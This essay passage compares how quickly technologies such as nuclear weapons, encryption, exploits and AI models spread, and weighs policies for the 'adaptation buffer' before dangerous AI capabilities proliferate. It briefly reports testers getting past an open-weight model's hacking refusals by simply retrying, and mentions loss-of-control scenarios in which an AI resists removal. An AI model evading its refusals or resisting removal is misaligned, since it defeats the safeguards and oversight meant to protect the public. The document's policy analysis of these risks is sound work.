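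Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for 16 years and EternalBlue for about five. The United States had the bomb to itself for only four years, and GCHQ had public-key encryption to itself for only three. Spies helped the Soviet Union, while Diffie and Hellman came up with public-key encryption independently. How long a secret lasts therefore depends heavily on how many other capable groups are looking for the same thing, and its owner may not know how many there are.

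More developers also mean more chances that one of them will sell or publish. If n developers decide independently, and each has a chance p of releasing a capability in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of ten developers has a 10% chance of releasing or selling a technology, the chance that at least one does is 65%. This calculation suits AI, where one open release is enough, and satellite pictures, where Russian sales weakened the case for American limits. It seems to fail for nuclear weapons, which ten states have built without any known sale. The chance that any one state sells them is close to zero, because it would be arming a possible enemy. The calculation also assumes that developers decide independently, which may not be true, since one government order can bind several companies.

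### Demand and free copying

Demand shortens a lag only when the people who want a technology, or someone acting for them, can pay for it. Fentanyl spread when dealers had a large market of people dependent on opioids, and public-key encryption became useful when strangers began to deal with each other over computer networks. But people with HIV in poor countries waited years for the treatment they needed because neither they nor their governments could pay for it.

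Criminals and hostile states could spread EternalBlue around the world within weeks of the leak because software is free to copy. But free copying speeds the spread only after someone releases the first copy. The people who knew about differential cryptanalysis could have shared it for free, but they kept it secret. Nuclear designs are also free to copy, but a design is only a small part of what it takes to build a bomb.

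Two factors explain the eight lags better than any single obstacle: what each new user must still make or obtain, and whether anyone who has the capability will release it, willingly or through a leak. A new nuclear power needs its own fissile material, and nobody sells finished bombs. The user of an open-weight model needs a download and some rented computing power, and several companies publish weights. People needed no equipment to look at spy satellite pictures, but for decades the governments that had them did not want to share them.

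### Stealth fighters and mobile phones

Economists who study adoption find that newer technologies spread faster. Fink and colleagues put the average lag at 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 years for those from after 2000, although their newest examples are all mobile networks. Gilli and Gilli seem to reach the opposite conclusion about weapons, arguing that imitation has become harder since the late nineteenth century because weapons have become much more complex.

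In their account, coming second is an advantage only if the imitator can fairly easily acquire both the necessary laboratories, factories and skills and the inventor's know-how. Complexity makes both harder to acquire. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Since n components form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, going from 300 components to 300,000 raises the number of pairs that might interfere with each other from about 45,000 to about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do, and much of what they learn stays within their team. The margins for error are also tiny. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

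Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts at imitation. In one, Germany tried to match the battleship *Dreadnought*, which made every existing battleship obsolete when Britain commissioned it in 1906. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships and had worked on outdated designs until late 1905, but it caught up within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, German gunners hit with 2.3% of their shots and British gunners with 2.45%.

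China had much more help in imitating the F-22, the stealth fighter that the United States brought into service in 2005. Chinese hackers stole about 50 terabytes of data, including designs for American stealth fighters, and China obtained an older American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. China's J-20 still took about 20 years from the start of the programme to entry into service in 2017, about as long as the F-22 had taken. It was also inferior to the F-22, mainly in its engines, electronics and stealth.

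Two cases cannot establish a trend over a century, and Germany had advantages that China lacked. The German company Krupp made better armour than its British rival, whereas China's aircraft industry had worked mainly from Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s. China has made a lot of progress since Gilli and Gilli wrote. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, from a British defence institute, reports that yearly production of the J-20 rose from about 20 in 2020 to about 120 in late 2025, and calls the newest version technologically mature. IISS's *Asia-Pacific Regional Security Assessment* judged in 2024 that the J-20 was almost certainly still easier to detect than the F-22, but that the overall gap between the two air forces' aircraft was far narrower than two decades earlier. Complexity seems to have slowed imitation without preventing it.

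The two findings are compatible because they concern different access stages. Gilli and Gilli studied replication by a rival that wanted to build a machine as good as the best, while Fink and colleagues studied use, largely of products that people could buy. Smartphones can be common in a country that cannot make a leading phone chip. Complexity can even speed up adoption while slowing replication if engineers build the difficult parts into an easy-to-use product, as the makers of PCR machines did.

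Leading AI models are complex too, yet DeepSeek caught up with o1-preview in about four months. AI developers use similar chips and many of the same published methods, whereas much of the equipment for building stealth aircraft has no civilian use. Someone who steals a model's weights also gets a finished model, while China still had to build aircraft from the designs it stole.

### Enriched uranium and advanced chips

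*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the advanced chips used for AI with enriched uranium. Strictly, a chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre more like an enrichment plant, because chips process data and are not the product.

The comparison with nuclear technology holds fairly well for building a leading AI model. Both require large, expensive facilities that are hard to hide, and both have civilian and harmful uses. Chips may even be easier to control at the source, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, while each dual-use item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. China is trying to overcome one such dependence. Arena's *Stealing Like a State* relays a Reuters report from December 2025 that Chinese engineers had assembled a prototype of the most advanced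 type of chip-printing machine, using parts from older machines by the Dutch company ASML.

Over time, chips are a weaker barrier than uranium. Physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, but the computing needed for a fixed AI capability keeps falling, so a limit on chips that blocks a capability today may not block it in three years. Kembery (2024) warned in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that controls designed for huge data centres would miss small models and decentralised training. Chips are also harder to detect at borders because they are not radioactive.

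The nuclear comparison fails for a finished model. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights, which lets people with moderate expertise skip the training. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, likewise contrasts rare nuclear materials with models that spread cheaply after release. The closest nuclear equivalent would be enriched uranium that anyone could copy for free. Chips still limit how many copies of a model someone can run at once, so chip controls can reduce the scale of misuse after a release, but they cannot undo the release.

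### How far the other cases resemble AI

Satellite imaging services closely resemble closed AI models, because the provider controls access until a competitor offers something similar. The comparison doesn't extend to open-weight models, because anyone can copy those models, whereas imaging companies never gave customers the technology itself.

Biology is a better guide to how AI might help with physical projects than to how AI models spread. Someone using a chatbot for biology still has to obtain materials and do the lab work, whereas a model used for hacking can carry out the steps itself. The model may fail to combine those steps, as GLM-5.3 did in most of Irregular's attack scenarios, but its developer can fix that with further training, without users having to learn anything.

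The history of drugs is mainly relevant to gatekeeping. Approval rules delayed hospitals more reliably than they delayed dealers, and registration schemes for AI models that can hack could similarly burden small security teams more than criminals. The comparison is limited because someone has to make and deliver every dose of a drug, which gives the police chances to intervene that they don't have with a downloaded file.

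Encryption is a good precedent for how hard it is to reverse a release, because the American government could not recall PGP and a developer cannot recall published weights. But a competent programmer could write a basic version of RSA from a short description, while someone with a description of a leading AI model would still have to pay for an enormous training run. Encryption also took a long time to become easy to use, whereas people can give a chatbot instructions in ordinary language. A forecast based on encryption is therefore likely to overestimate how easily AI can be replicated from a description and underestimate how quickly people will adopt it after release.

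Leaked exploits are the closest match for AI hacking, because anyone can copy them and use them almost immediately. But an exploit stops working on computers whose owners install the patch, while a downloaded model can still be used to find other flaws. The estimate that half of a stock of secret zero-days would last 3 to 12 years does not apply to AI models, because it is based on how often someone finds the same flaw again. A rival AI developer only needs a model of similar ability, which took Z.ai months to develop.

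### The limits of eight cases

Eight cases are too few to separate eight explanations. Even if each explanation either applied or didn't, there would be 256 possible combinations, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them. The cases are also not a random sample. All are well documented, most of the technologies eventually spread, and the two AI cases involve some of the same companies and methods.

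The measurements are only roughly comparable. Ordinary use can mean looking at a picture, taking a drug or downloading a program. The starting points also differ, since the satellite lag begins with a secret flight and the AI lags begin with public announcements or releases, which can come months after a model finishes training.

Even specialists with much better information about a single case have made large errors in both directions. Houghton (2014) recounts in *(W)Archives* that, at the end of the Second World War, American intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, the head of the Manhattan Project expected it to take 20 years, and President Truman thought it would never happen. The Soviet Union took four years. Predictions about Iran were too early. Hymans reports that most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s were that Iran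 would have a bomb by 2000, and that officials later moved the date to 2005, 2010 and then 2015.

None of the older technologies could do most of the research on its own successors. Computers help engineers design better computers, and laboratory techniques help biologists invent new techniques, but people have directed the work and done much of it themselves. Makrehchi suggests that AI would be unlike earlier technologies if it could substantially improve its own training without human oversight.

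Kembery thinks that AI able to automate AI research might quickly reduce the computing needed for dangerous capabilities, which would help developers with small budgets. But a leading developer that kept its best model for its own research could improve faster than rivals without access to it. If both happened, the public would get any given capability sooner but fall further behind the best models.

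## What can be done in the time before a capability spreads

Defenders had 143 days between the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner calls such an interval an adaptation buffer, the time between when people know a misusable capability is coming and when it spreads widely. Researchers disagree about how hard governments should try to lengthen this buffer and how much they should rely on limiting the harm after a capability spreads.

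### Keeping dangerous AI from spreading

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for nonproliferation. They want governments to track advanced chips so that terrorists and criminals can't get them, and developers to protect model weights from theft. They also want technical safeguards that make models less useful for attacks. One reason they give is that attackers often have the advantage. Operators of critical infrastructure can leave known flaws unpatched for years or even decades, so better tools for finding flaws may help intruders more than owners.

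This policy becomes harder to maintain as the cost of reaching a given capability falls. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a beginner attack a power grid. A government can find the huge data centres that train the best models of the day, but to control a fixed capability it must watch ever smaller ones. If it monitored every training run costing $100 million or more and costs fell sixfold a year, it would have to lower that threshold to about $17 million after one year and $460,000 after three to cover the same capability.

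Toner imagines nuclear weapons needing less and less uranium. Eventually the authorities would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. Some governments may already doubt that such controls can work for hacking. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries warned that AI was accelerating cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that they no longer think governments can keep AI hacking abilities from malicious actors.

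Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial reply, because they present nonproliferation as a way to give society time to become more resilient, not as a permanent solution. Toner read their paper as a case for preventing spread indefinitely, but has found that many other advocates of nonproliferation want only a year or two of delay. If the goal is only delay, the disagreement is mostly about how much surveillance and lost access that delay is worth. Toner's argument is strong against controls that must last five years, but much weaker if they need to last only one.

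### Using the adaptation buffer

The buffer for a capability is a difference between two dates:

buffer = date of wide access − date of clear warning

There are therefore two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers and governments can delay wide access, for example by keeping new models private for a while, which Toner supports. Researchers can also give earlier warning by forecasting capabilities and by running trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. A good forecast can start the buffer before anyone has demonstrated the capability.

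Toner suggests using the time to train infrastructure operators, build the newest AI into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. These are sketches, and Toner claims no expertise in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Many of the measures don't involve AI, so they don't depend on defenders having better models than attackers.

Forecasters have had some success predicting AI test scores. According to *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, researchers predicted in early 2025 that the top score on a demanding programming test would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. Leading models scored around 80% in early 2026, and Mythos Preview then scored 93%. But a test score doesn't show when a model becomes dangerous or when others will match it. The earlier trend in hacking ability suggested that an open-weight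 model like GLM-5.3 would arrive at least six months later than it did.

Toner concedes that buffers may be too short if AI advances very quickly, especially if several threats arrive within a few years alongside economic and political upheaval. A new technique could also suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 came close to this, since it got better at hacking through further training of an existing base model. If someone published a cheap way to do the same with an older open-weight model, there might be almost no buffer.

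Toner answers that using a short buffer well is still better than restricting access. This is persuasive when useful defences can be ready in time, but the case for temporary controls is stronger when none can, because extra months of delay are then worth more.

The argument also doesn't cover loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human direction. People have long adapted to criminals using new tools, but they have no experience of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Toner thinks chip controls may be useful against this risk, because they would limit the few developers at the frontier rather than everyone who wants an older capability.

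### Resilience and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they give the example of a fraudulent email meant to steal an employee's password. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud. Email filters and browser warnings can work whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

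There is good evidence that safeguards inside open-weight models are weak. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI's testers got around the refusals by trying a few more times.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI will change the economy slowly, because companies must build products and reorganise work before they benefit from a new capability. They don't apply this argument to misuse. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Their case for resilience depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability.

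Hospitals, schools and power companies are slow to adopt new technology, which makes resilience harder to achieve. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on how to give defenders better access to AI for cybersecurity, warns that they often adopt new tools later than attackers do.

The best historical evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism comes from automated tools for finding software flaws. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it crash. Such tools have outperformed unaided people for years and are free to download, yet defenders came to rely on them, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Even so, the early internet was insecure enough that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

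Recent experience is less encouraging. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that Mythos Preview and other new models have helped people find more software flaws, and find them faster, but have not led to faster repairs. A better fuzzer helps a program's maker find a flaw, but the maker must still write a patch and thousands of owners must install it.

In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers can surprise even its developers. Thompson thought this justified extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that resilience helps wherever and whenever a danger appears, whereas strict nonproliferation would require control over open-weight releases and even paid access to capable models, and the demands would grow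 as AI improved. They do accept milder measures, such as voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders more time if done well.

They also concede that the US government has neglected resilience. Building resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This is awkward for their argument, because a strategy that needs years of competent government isn't obviously more realistic than one that needs tight control of chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also calls current resilience efforts uneven and largely untested. Still, many resilience measures would be useful even if the forecasts about AI were wrong, which is harder to say of a licensing system.

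### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a more systematic way to choose defences. It describes the path to harm as a chain: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Nonproliferation acts on the first two steps, while adaptation takes them as given and aims to reduce the harm that follows.

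Their example of a terrorist cyberattack on infrastructure shows the three kinds of adaptation:

- *Avoidance* makes the attempt less likely, for instance through international cooperation to prosecute attackers.
- *Defence* makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by using AI to find and patch flaws.
- *Remedy* reduces the damage after an attack succeeds, for instance through backup power in hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

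These can be treated as factors in a simple product:

expected damage = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose criminals make 20 attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of causing $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. Halving the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds, and the damage from each success would reduce it to $12.5 million. The actual reduction would be somewhat smaller because attackers would move to weaker targets.

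Remedies have an advantage when time is short, because many don't depend on the details of the attack. A hospital can install a generator without knowing which model or flaw an attacker will use, whereas developers can't write a patch until someone finds the flaw.

Bernardi and colleagues say that society must repeatedly assess the risks, choose responses, and then carry them out and measure whether they work. They define resilience as the capacity to do this. This cycle can be very slow. Measures to reduce smoking took decades even after its effects were widely understood. The framework helps generate options but does not rank them, and they make no claims about the merits of their examples.

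Unlike Toner, they also apply adaptation to loss of control. In their scenario, institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI systems that people can no longer supervise. They suggest responses such as requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions and removing harmful AI systems from important roles. These measures seem better suited to this scenario than to one in which an AI system actively resists removal.

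The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes judging whether to publish a model's weights partly by society's resilience, meaning how much harm it can absorb at the time. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in two years, if defences improve faster than threats.

### Which defences fit into three to seven months

The table compares the time some defences have taken, or are due to take, with lags of three and seven months. The three-month lag is Raschka's December figure for general ability, and the seven-month lag is the top of AISI's July range for hacking. For example, if a capability will spread seven months after its first public demonstration, a defence that needs 11 months must start four months before that demonstration.

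| Defence | Time | Latest start with a 3-month lag | Latest start with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching a flaw under attack, median organisation | 87 days | At the demonstration | 4 months after |
| Finishing the post-quantum switch at Anthropic and OpenAI | Up to 7 months | 4 months before | At the demonstration |
| First authorised Covid-19 vaccine, from publication of the genome | 11 months | 8 months before | 4 months before |
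| New US DNA-screening policy, from publication to full effect | 11 months | 8 months before | 4 months before |
| The same policy, from the order to replace the old one | 29 months | 26 months before | 22 months before |
| Finishing Britain's highest-priority post-quantum switches | 4 years | 45 months before | 41 months before |

Patching is the only measure that clearly fits into the time before a capability spreads, and only for some organisations. Half of organisations take more than 87 days to install patches. If they installed them at a constant rate, 32% would still be exposed after 143 days and 18% after seven months. The true shares are probably higher, since some operators leave flaws open for years. The 87 days exclude the time needed to find the flaw and write the patch.

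The post-quantum figures count only the time remaining as of December 2026, and both companies already planned to switch. An organisation starting from nothing would need longer. The gap between seven months and four years mainly reflects the difference between two rich technology companies and a whole country's important systems.

The vaccine figure is also a best case. The first authorisations came in December 2020, but protecting most of the population took much longer. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic in July 2026, said that defending against an engineered pandemic virus would take several years at best, and feared that a capable model could help someone make one quickly. No one can develop a vaccine for an unknown virus in advance, so starting early means investing in factories, treatments that work against many viruses, and stocks of protective equipment.

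Governments don't always use the time well, even with clear warning. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Adler (2025) took this as a sign that a freely downloadable equivalent would follow, in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* The US government ordered its DNA-screening rules replaced that same month, but the new rules take full effect only after the 29 months in the table. Even with a lag of ten months, open-weight models would have matched Opus 4's general ability by March 2026.

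In biology, the delay may have done little harm so far, because anyone who downloads a model must still do the laboratory work. The time before wide misuse can therefore be longer than the time before a model becomes available. Hacking has no such extra delay, so the defences against it that take longest to put in place are the most urgent to start early.

### When a developer keeps a model to itself

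A developer can delay spread by using its best model only internally. But outsiders may then not know the capability exists, or that they should prepare for it. After Anthropic's warning about Opus 4, Adler, who had led tests for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, pointed out that another company might already have an equally capable model and be using it in secret.

Suppose immediate release would let rivals publish an equivalent after 5 months. If the developer instead keeps the model secret for 8 months, a rival publishes one 12 months from the start. Secrecy has delayed spread by 7 months, but outside defenders have 4 months to prepare instead of 5. If the developer had disclosed the capability at once but kept the model private, defenders could have had up to 12 months.

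Mythos Preview may be a milder example. If it finished training in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, GLM-5.3's weights appeared about 194 days later. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and launched Project Glasswing roughly 51 days into that period, about a quarter of the way through.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that a developer using AI internally to speed up its research could reach dangerous capabilities before governments notice. Safety measures and government would then fall behind the technology, a problem the paper calls adaptation lag. A thief could also steal a model whose existence was secret, and the capability would spread without any public warning. Clymer and colleagues expect that protecting AI software from the most capable attackers will take years, and estimate that most safety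 practices need more than two years of preparation. These estimates are based on judgement rather than measurement, but if they are right, developers can't wait until they have a dangerous model to improve their security.

### Telling governments early

Clymer and colleagues propose that developers rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. When they wrote, in April 2025, the American and British institutes that test AI assessed models only before external release. The proposal would add continuous testing of internal models, and governments could also interview technical staff. Clymer and colleagues think governments may also need new legal powers to act on the warnings they receive.

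Other proposals cover the period before release. Adler wants mandatory tests with a minimum testing period, so that a careful company doesn't lose ground to one that rushes. Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Pre-release tests would give no warning about a model its developer never intends to release, so they don't replace disclosure of internal capabilities.

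Adler suggests using objective inputs, such as the computing power or data used in training, to decide which models to test. But a rule based only on the size of the original training run could miss later improvements like GLM-5.3's, so repeated tests of what models can do are a better trigger.

Unlike a public announcement, confidential disclosure doesn't tell rivals what to look for. In December 2026, for example, the NSA urged a faster switch to new encryption without revealing the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had found. But hospitals and small software companies can't act on a warning that stays classified. The government may also prefer to exploit what it learns, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. A duty to inform the government therefore protects the public only if the government must also pass on what defenders need to know.

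A duty to inform one's home government does little for people in other countries. Z.ai would report to the Chinese government, which might not warn American hospitals, and the US government might not pass on American companies' reports to hospitals in China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate to prevent AI-assisted biological weapons because it would be at risk too. Adler points to earlier bans on chemical weapons as evidence that rivals can reach such agreements. The nuclear case suggests that such agreements can help, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years after the first bomb, and open-weight models now follow closed ones within months.
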